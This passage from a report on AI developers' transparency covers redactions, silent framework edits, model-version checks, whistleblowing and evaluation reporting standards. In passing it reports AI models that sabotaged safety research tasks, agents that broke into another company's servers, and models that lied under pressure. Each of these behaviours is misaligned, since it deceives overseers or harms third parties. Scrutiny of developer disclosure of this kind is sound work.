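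Anthropic is less willing to include legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company about METR's assessment on November 27. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the full version or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused in a letter on December 4 to provide the report or the missing information. White's only reason for all the redactions was that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

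Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets, but he did not accept that this ruled out showing them privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress also seek the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

Byrne's distinction is sound. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the information would speed up a rival only if it leaked. Each additional reader increases that risk, but White doesn't argue in the letter that the committee couldn't keep a secret, and Anthropic had already accepted some risk by sharing the material with METR. A committee also has an advantage over METR because it doesn't need a good relationship with Anthropic to do its work. It may have less technical expertise, so ideally it could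 question METR's researchers in private about the redacted evidence.

### A redaction that Anthropic's own model criticized

Anthropic used a different kind of trusted reader for its August risk report. It had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal records. The resulting review, which Anthropic published, included the objection that the company had redacted an important incident in full when it could have described it in general terms.

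A less detailed version might give the month, the general kind of event, how serious it was and whether Anthropic had fixed the cause, while leaving out the sensitive details. If the model was right, only part of the account needed to be secret, but Anthropic removed the whole account.

The model has an obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic trained it, chose which records it could read and decided whether to publish the result. A model might be too lenient toward its developer, or it might have learned to include a few criticisms because people expect them in a review. Publishing mild criticism can also make a company look more honest than it is.

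Still, this criticism deserves more weight than praise from the same model would, because it went against Anthropic's interest. The model also had access to the internal records. But readers can't see the incident, so they can't tell how much Anthropic could safely have described. An outside evaluator with the unredacted report could check whether Anthropic could safely have described more, and publish only a yes-or-no answer.

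### The least reproducible claims

Even when redactions are well justified, they tend to make the most important safety claims the hardest to reproduce. Anyone with enough money can rerun a public programming benchmark to check a developer's score, but hardly anyone can rerun a secret test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, where an error would matter far more.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the general case for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that outsiders will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on evaluators' judgment. This matters particularly for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it.

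Openness would also help expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it did a good job, and a developer can hire a friendly one. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, since private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. This complicates the trade-secret argument. Safety may justify withholding information that would help rivals make their models more powerful, but it is also a reason to publish information that would help them make their models safer. The decision is harder when the same evidence would do both.

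Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't expect complete transparency. In its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could. The November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, falls well short of that standard. METR's own staff disagreed about the pace of progress even though they had the full evidence, so outsiders have good reason to want to see it.

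A government institute could reproduce results privately by running its own secret questions on every developer's models. This would allow an independent check without giving the questions to attackers. The public would still have to trust the institute, but it would no longer depend on the developer alone.

### A test for withholding

Withholding is easiest to justify if the developer can give good answers to these questions:

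- What harm would publishing this particular item cause, and who would cause it?
- Could the developer avoid that harm by publishing a less detailed version, such as a score without the questions or an incident without the technical details?
- Do readers know what kind of material is missing, and whether the conclusion depends on it?
- Has someone independent seen the full version, and can they publicly object if the redacted one is misleading?
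- When will the reason for secrecy expire?

The redactions from METR's GPT-5 evaluation do well on the third question because Sato listed them and explained that they hadn't changed the conclusions. The early 2026 pilot does worse because readers couldn't tell where all the removals were or whether a company had left. If Mythos 5 was right about the redacted incident in the August report, that redaction fails on the second question.

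The case for Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment is mixed. The company has named a harm, METR has seen the full evidence, and METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on material it couldn't publish. But Anthropic gave the same reason for every redaction, so outsiders can't judge whether a less detailed version of each item would have been safe, and it gave no date for releasing any of them. Figures on how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors in two years, and Anthropic could promise to publish them then.

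## How outsiders detect omissions and changes

Readers can see a redaction and ask the developer about it, but they have to discover an omission or unannounced edit before they can ask. Outsiders can compare versions of a document, check whether the tested model is the one on sale, compare the developer's results with other people's, or hear from an employee. Each method misses some cases and can lead someone to accuse a developer unfairly.

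### Saving and comparing documents

The simplest way to detect changes is to save every document on the day it appears. A researcher who didn't can often find an old copy in the Internet Archive, which saves web pages at irregular intervals. To check whether a file has changed, the researcher compares its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, with the hash of the saved copy. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so checking even a 300-page card takes seconds. If the hashes differ, the researcher compares the two texts and checks whether the developer's change log lists each difference.

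Comparing archived versions of a document can reveal edits that a developer makes without changing the file's name or version number. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that had been replaced in this way, two of them with material changes. But an archive can miss a version that was online only briefly, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to have existed. Comparing versions also cannot reveal results that no version included, such as those of tests 6 and 7 in the ten-test example.

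A changed hash isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because exporting the same text to a new PDF usually changes it and many real edits are trivial. For example, two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded in its change log that it had standardized the spelling of words such as "behaviour".

The same log also covers a more important change, to the card's description of a safeguard. As first described, the safeguard would, without notifying the user, make the model less effective at helping to build frontier AI models. After what Willison, a software blogger, called a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. It then rewrote the description and removed a footnote about the earlier version. The log gives the footnote's section and subject but not its text, so readers need an old copy of the card to see it.

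The Midas Project, a nonprofit group, does this kind of comparison continuously. Its Watchtower site logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where the group thinks a company broke its own rules. Gallagher describes several of its findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

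Grok 4.1 Thinking then scored 49% on MASK, just under the 50% limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but xAI's model card lists it as a dishonesty rate, up from 43% for Grok 4. The test has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about 3 points and the score can't establish whether the model is under the limit. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with general wording about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of that revision. Someone reading only the current framework would have no reason to compare a new model's MASK score with 50%.

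### What change logs leave out

Zhu's study measures how much a reader would miss by relying on a developer's own account of a revision. It covers safety frameworks but not system cards, so its figures don't show how often developers silently edit cards. The frameworks do matter for cards, because readers judge a card against the promises in them, including which tests the developer will run and what it will publish.

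The study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, from seven developers. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". Zhu's procedure was as follows:

1. List the commitments in the earlier version and find each one's counterpart in the later version.
2. Record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Record new commitments as additions.
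3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly they are bound, how much the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.
4. Read the developer's account of the revision, and decide whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

A change is announced if the developer's account explains how the commitment changed. Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a high-risk model but now allows release with safeguards, and it states this in its change log. A change is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining how it changed. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling ("2x") from its threshold for faster AI research, but wrote in its announcement only that it had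 "sharpened" its definitions.

Some changes are not announced. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The next version of its framework has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this difference among the twelve items in the change log.

Zhu then calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

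lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs.

| Framework revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
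| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% |

The lenient rate for all eight is 30%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 35%. The 95% interval for the strict rate is 59% to 69%. Commitments about what the developer will disclose from its evaluations did slightly worse than average, with a strict rate of 69%.

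Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words, but it leaves 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The best remedy for omissions seems to be a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have learned the direction of only three.

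### Weaker commitments and vaguer announcements

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This share doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became, and it leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these count as strengthenings, weakenings are just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counts changes that strengthen a commitment in one respect but weaken it in another as weakenings. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings among changes to existing commitments from 75% to 70%.

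Developers mentioned weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were more likely to say which way a commitment had moved if they had made it stronger. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study depends heavily on AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 first coded each commitment into the categories above. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Some of the resulting codes differed from those produced by three further runs of the same model, so Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows and had new copies of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers.

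These checks lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. They found vague mentions of many changes that Zhu had first called silent. The strict rate fell less because it still counts vaguely mentioned changes as silent. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as a mention.

No other person has coded the data independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed well with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed less about which were announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. All these models come from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that they favored Anthropic, but related models may make the same mistakes. Zhu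 has released the data and instructions, so others can check the coding.

The choice of unit affects the results too. If a section of a framework counts as announced when the developer announces any change in it, the strict rate falls from 64% to 49%. Zhu has no comparable figure for other industries, so we can't say whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing revisions.

Zhu calls a change "silent" if a reader could not find it in the developer's account, and draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a change log may list the improvements they worked on and overlook the rest. A commitment may also have moved to another document, so Zhu searched those too. For example, some of Anthropic's commitments on security audits reappear in weaker form in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document written for regulators. A researcher who compared only the main policies would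 wrongly report that these commitments had disappeared. Checking the framework has become harder because Anthropic has withdrawn its three earlier versions and left only a log of what changed.

### An open correction and a silent edit

A developer may change a reported number to hide something or to fix a mistake. xAI measures how often its models answer harmful requests, using several thousand prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. In the Grok 4.1 card, it disclosed that the results in its earlier cards covered only the English prompts, an error it discovered while testing the new model. It reported Grok 4.1's results in all six languages and warned that they were "not directly comparable to previous results".

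This is a correction because xAI identified the error and its effect on comparisons. If xAI had replaced the numbers in an old card without comment, that would have been a silent edit. xAI would also have misled readers if it had used all six languages for Grok 4.1 without mentioning the change. Comparing file hashes would not have detected this, because no old file would have changed.

The correction is incomplete, and the card gives no corrected rates for earlier models, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.1 refuses harmful requests more reliably than Grok 4. Someone who reads only an older card, or a database built from it, could still mistake the English result for a multilingual one. xAI could have fixed this by adding a dated note to each affected card with the old figure, the new figure and the cause. OpenAI's log at the top of the Astra card comes closer to this.

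The case also shows how a careful comparison of numbers can lead to a false accusation. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its thinking mode and 5% without it. A researcher who compared these figures with the earlier ones but skipped the explanation might report a change in safety that came partly or wholly from the added languages.

Anthropic made a correction that could look like suppression of an outside finding. On April 8, 2026, the day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, it changed the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. A reader who compared that report with the original card would have found a discrepancy. Anthropic said it had used an earlier draft of the report. In the same update, it removed a quotation that it had credited to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude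 Opus 4.6.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

The model behind a product name can change even if its card doesn't. The name may be an alias, which points to one snapshot, or fixed version, in May and another in July. Aliases are convenient for customers who always want the latest version, but a safety result for the May snapshot may not apply to the July one.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat". Programmers could request a model by that name throughout a 19-month period in which DeepSeek's release notes documented ten different releases behind it. These changes weren't silent, but a programmer who never read the notes would have had no warning.

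Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their models, using 29 questions about how each developer documents versions and changes. They wanted to know whether an outsider could trace a published safety test to the model that answers a customer's request.

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
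| Documents how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the tested snapshot is the one customers get | 0 |

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether that is the version it tested. Anthropic is the only developer that names its tested snapshot, but it gets just partial credit because it reports some danger scores as the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Those scores therefore don't describe the released model alone.

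Naming the snapshot wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the answers a customer gets also depend on hidden instructions, filters and software that decides which model handles a request. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. A tester could therefore get different answers from the same model depending on where they bought access, and would be wrong to blame OpenAI for the difference.

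In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI writes that its results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it says otherwise, and that it never silently switches users to other models. These promises are useful, but customers can't check them. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, xAI previously served Grok 4.1 to some users in a two-week "silent rollout" and published the card with the later official release.

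Abraham and Bucknall's zero out of nine means that outsiders can't check whether the model a developer tested is the one it sold. It isn't evidence that any developer sold a different one. The scores are less certain than they look, because one person assigned them using public information. But the other researcher audited the evidence, and they searched for counterexamples whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question.

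On February 12, 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update.

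Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Deep Think's extra computation could explain some of the jump in the score. Outsiders could check if Google published which model snapshot each product runs on.

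### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a model the same prompts every two weeks and recording what it refuses. A sudden change in refusals suggests that the developer has altered something, even if the product name is the same, but it doesn't show whether that was the model, a filter or the hidden instructions. Tests through a programming interface may miss a change that affects only the chatbot.

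Chance will produce some false alarms. Suppose a researcher measures a model's refusal rate every two weeks, compares it with the previous one, and treats a difference as real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If the model never changes, the 26 comparisons in a year will produce an average of 1.3 false alarms. Tracking 20 topics separately raises the average to 26 false alarms a year. A sensible researcher would repeat a surprising result with new samples before publishing it.

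Developers' terms of service make this work riskier. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or have broad rules against competing use that could cover it. Cohere came second in their scorecard with 22 points, one behind OpenAI, but its terms prohibit benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a rule against competing use, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same to an academic, but the risk might still deter a small research group.

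### Comparing a card with other evidence

Comparing a card with outside evaluators' own reports can reveal findings that the developer left out or described too favorably. This method fails if an evaluator published nothing or the developer could veto its report.

Outsiders can also compare a developer's safety report with its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a High rating for cyberattack ability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought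 the wording was clear. Comparing the documents exposed the discrepancy, but no independent party had the authority to settle the disagreement before release.

The most direct check is to repeat a test. The outsider needs enough money to run it, and must use the same model snapshot, questions and settings. If any of these differ, a lower score may only reflect the difference. For example, an outsider testing the original Fable 5's ability to build AI models might have got poor results because of its hidden safeguard, and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

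The Centre for AI Security and Safety, hosted by the Norwegian research organization Simula, examined this problem in Anthropic's June card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. The centre reached this conclusion by comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, rather than by trying to repeat the tests. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large amounts of computation or on settings that customers can't buy.

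A result that outsiders can't reproduce may still be correct. When Simula published its article, outsiders couldn't test the models because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with an emergency US export order. The centre found similar problems in the OpenAI and Google cards. It said that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about comparisons with competitors and about test questions leaking into training data, but criticized Anthropic for no longer giving some details about such leaks.

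Its more serious charge is that Anthropic reported safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The evidence for this is mixed:

- The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The charge is fair here, because Anthropic left the finding out of its executive summary, where it described the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A ratio alone doesn't show how common the problem is, though, since both a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are sevenfold.
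- The charge is weaker for self-harm, because Anthropic mentions those regressions in the summary.
- On prompt injection, the centre judged the new model and its safeguards less effective. In the summary, Anthropic reports scores between those of two earlier models on some agent safety tests, and the best result yet on one outside prompt injection benchmark. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on the test and on which older model one chooses for comparison.

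This kind of review requires no access to the model and can show where a developer's summary is more favorable than the results. But the reviewers relied on Anthropic to disclose the regressions they criticized, so they could not have found one that the card omitted entirely.

### Whistleblowers and their legal protection

An employee may know about a test that appears in no public document and could become a whistleblower, someone who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to managers, the authorities or the public. In the ten-test example, someone on the evaluation team could reveal that tests 6 and 7 existed and had alarming results, which outsiders could not learn by comparing documents.

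Employees can also be wrong. Someone might see an alarming score and leave the project before colleagues find that the grading software was broken. If that person later accuses the company of hiding the score, the company may struggle to defend itself in public without revealing confidential details. An accusation is more reliable if the employee can give dates, test names and records to an investigator who also hears the company's explanation.

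Legal protection for employees who disclose omissions is narrow. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports of a violation or a serious danger, and leaving a bad score out of a system card may be neither. They also tend to protect only reports to particular recipients, such as a regulator. An employee who sends the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator may break a confidentiality agreement.

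California's AI safety law has specific protections for whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw the result of test 6 might have to rely on more general employment law.

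### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled or how.

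The researchers said that OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

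The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and parts of both could be true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work that the company asked for, and a company can enforce such a rule more harshly when the information is embarrassing. Nothing in Chan's report suggests that the three had revealed a result missing from a system card, so the case doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding one.

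The dismissals could still affect what outsiders learn. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about them had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed may say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting an independent reviewer examine whether the three broke them.

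## Reporting standards and what they reveal

A reporting standard lists what a system card should contain. Critics can use it to name a missing item, which the developer can then add, whereas a complaint that the card is vague gives the developer little to act on.

### How STREAM scores a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capability evaluations. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and elsewhere published it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting results from chemical and biological benchmarks, but doesn't fully cover red-teaming or uplift trials.

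| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used only some |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of error and the number of runs |
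| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, and how much time they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, and most have further requirements for full credit. A report earns 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and no points otherwise. Graders apply the first five categories to each test separately and the last one to the report as a whole. Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a report doesn't need to describe human graders for a test graded by software), so fewer than 28 usually apply to any one test.

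Under STREAM, a report must earn full marks on every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinize its tests. Half points recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

Only information in the report itself counts. A developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's original paper unless its report repeats them. This rule discourages the chains of referrals found in Google's Gemini Flash cards, though it seems harsh. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

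### One criterion applied to Claude Opus 4

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. One of its examples is a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that the questions covered "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but didn't include any of them.

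The relevant criterion requires a sample question with an answer, so this passage scores 0. Anthropic could have earned half a point by printing one question and answer, even with the pathogen's name and the dangerous steps blacked out. For the full point, it also needed to say whether the question was typical of the test. STREAM's invented example includes a heavily redacted question and places it at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

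Without sample questions, readers can't tell whether the evaluation tests recall of facts or the ability to plan. A high score would be more worrying if it tests planning. Anthropic could have fixed this omission in a paragraph.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports at the time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams and asked for objections. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

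| Report and test | Criteria that applied | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4, highest count for any test | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, highest count for any test | 19 | 5 (26%) |

The three reports had different gaps, so each developer could have improved its report by adopting its rivals' practices. For example, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. On 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report was partly or fully adequate, and on eight of those, at least one was fully adequate.

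Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Even the improved chart has a mismatch. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. STREAM also has a criterion requiring developers to disclose important differences between the test people took and the one the model took.

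The same choice of format obscured the progress of OpenAI's models. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version. When SecureBio, which developed the test, ran both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who relied on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

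None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Developers may have left out sample questions to protect secrets or to keep the questions out of training data. Neither reason is strong when a single redacted question would be enough. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists task examples among what evaluators can publish. It puts in-depth evaluation methods in a second tier, for sharing among trusted networks, so developers have some support for withholding elicitation details. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent body check those details and publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

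### How 2026 cards compare

These scores are now out of date. They cover three models from about ten weeks. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they called for others to score newer ones.

A rough comparison with two 2026 cards suggests uneven progress on the last of those gaps. Anthropic's September card still had no formula for combining its test results. Reed and colleagues had found the same weakness in the Claude 4 report, which gave a threshold for each benchmark without explaining how the results would add up to a higher risk level. They would have accepted an indicative set of results that Anthropic could revise, rather than a binding rule.

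OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card came closer by giving numerical thresholds for the Critical level in biology. This comparison covers only a few of the 28 criteria, so it can't replace a full scoring of either card.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM includes little about the relationship between an outside evaluator and the developer. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that reports also cover who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points.

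| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| Method | 1.15 |
| The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts readers need to judge an evaluator's independence. Only three of the 20, all published by Cohere or Google, scored above zero on how evaluators were selected and paid. The reports by METR and the UK government's AI institute scored zero on this item, although both organizations exist partly to provide an outside check. A zero means that readers couldn't tell from the report whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest.

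Some evaluators now disclose more. For example, METR disclosed more about payment and access when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio follows published principles, based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, that are meant to keep its assessments independent and transparent. It has also published reports on pre-release tests separately from the developers' cards.

*Audit Cards* gives a report full marks for review even if nobody reviewed the evaluation, as long as the report discloses and justifies this. This makes sense as a measure of reporting, because readers benefit from knowing that there was no review. But a high score isn't evidence that the evaluation had any independent oversight.

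### A short form and a large database

Another problem is that results are often scattered across papers, blog posts and developer pages. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose collecting them in a short form with the same rows for every model. As a trial, they filled it in for three models from public documents.

| Model | Capability results | Safety results | Outside risk assessments |
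|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B Instruct) | 9 | 1, an average over six datasets | None found |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | None found | None found |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | None found | None found |

A fixed form makes the imbalance obvious because it keeps the empty rows. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no concrete findings, so the safety row stays blank. The short format also has a drawback, since the single safety score for OLMo 2 could conceal a very poor result on one of the six datasets. Dhar and colleagues describe the form as preliminary and say its usefulness still needs testing.

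The similarly named *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, automatically applies a common format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For each result, the software flags missing test settings, shows who reported it and compares it with scores others have reported for the same model. It also measures how fully each benchmark is documented.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The settings most often missing are the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the settings needed to rerun the test, and developers disclosed none.

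For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, all scores come from one party, so readers can rarely compare them with outside results. Several organizations reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them. In one extreme case, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for a Llama 3.2 model on a general knowledge benchmark, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Differences in setup may explain much of this disagreement, but readers can't check when the settings are missing.

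The reporting framework behind the tool also includes questions about what happens before publication, such as whether there were pilot runs and whether each run was logged. The answers could expose unreported results, but the tool omits most of these questions because the answers are rarely public and evaluators might not fill out a longer form. It does have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, which is blank for all 635 benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the tool, says readers can report a wrong or missing number if they have a source for it.

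The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on 100 indicators. Some concern evaluations, such as whether a company publishes tests of its model's risks and whether outsiders could reproduce them. Many others cover topics such as training data and computation. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the indicators and the list of companies also changed, so the fall doesn't show that evaluation reporting got worse.

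### Complete documentation and good evidence

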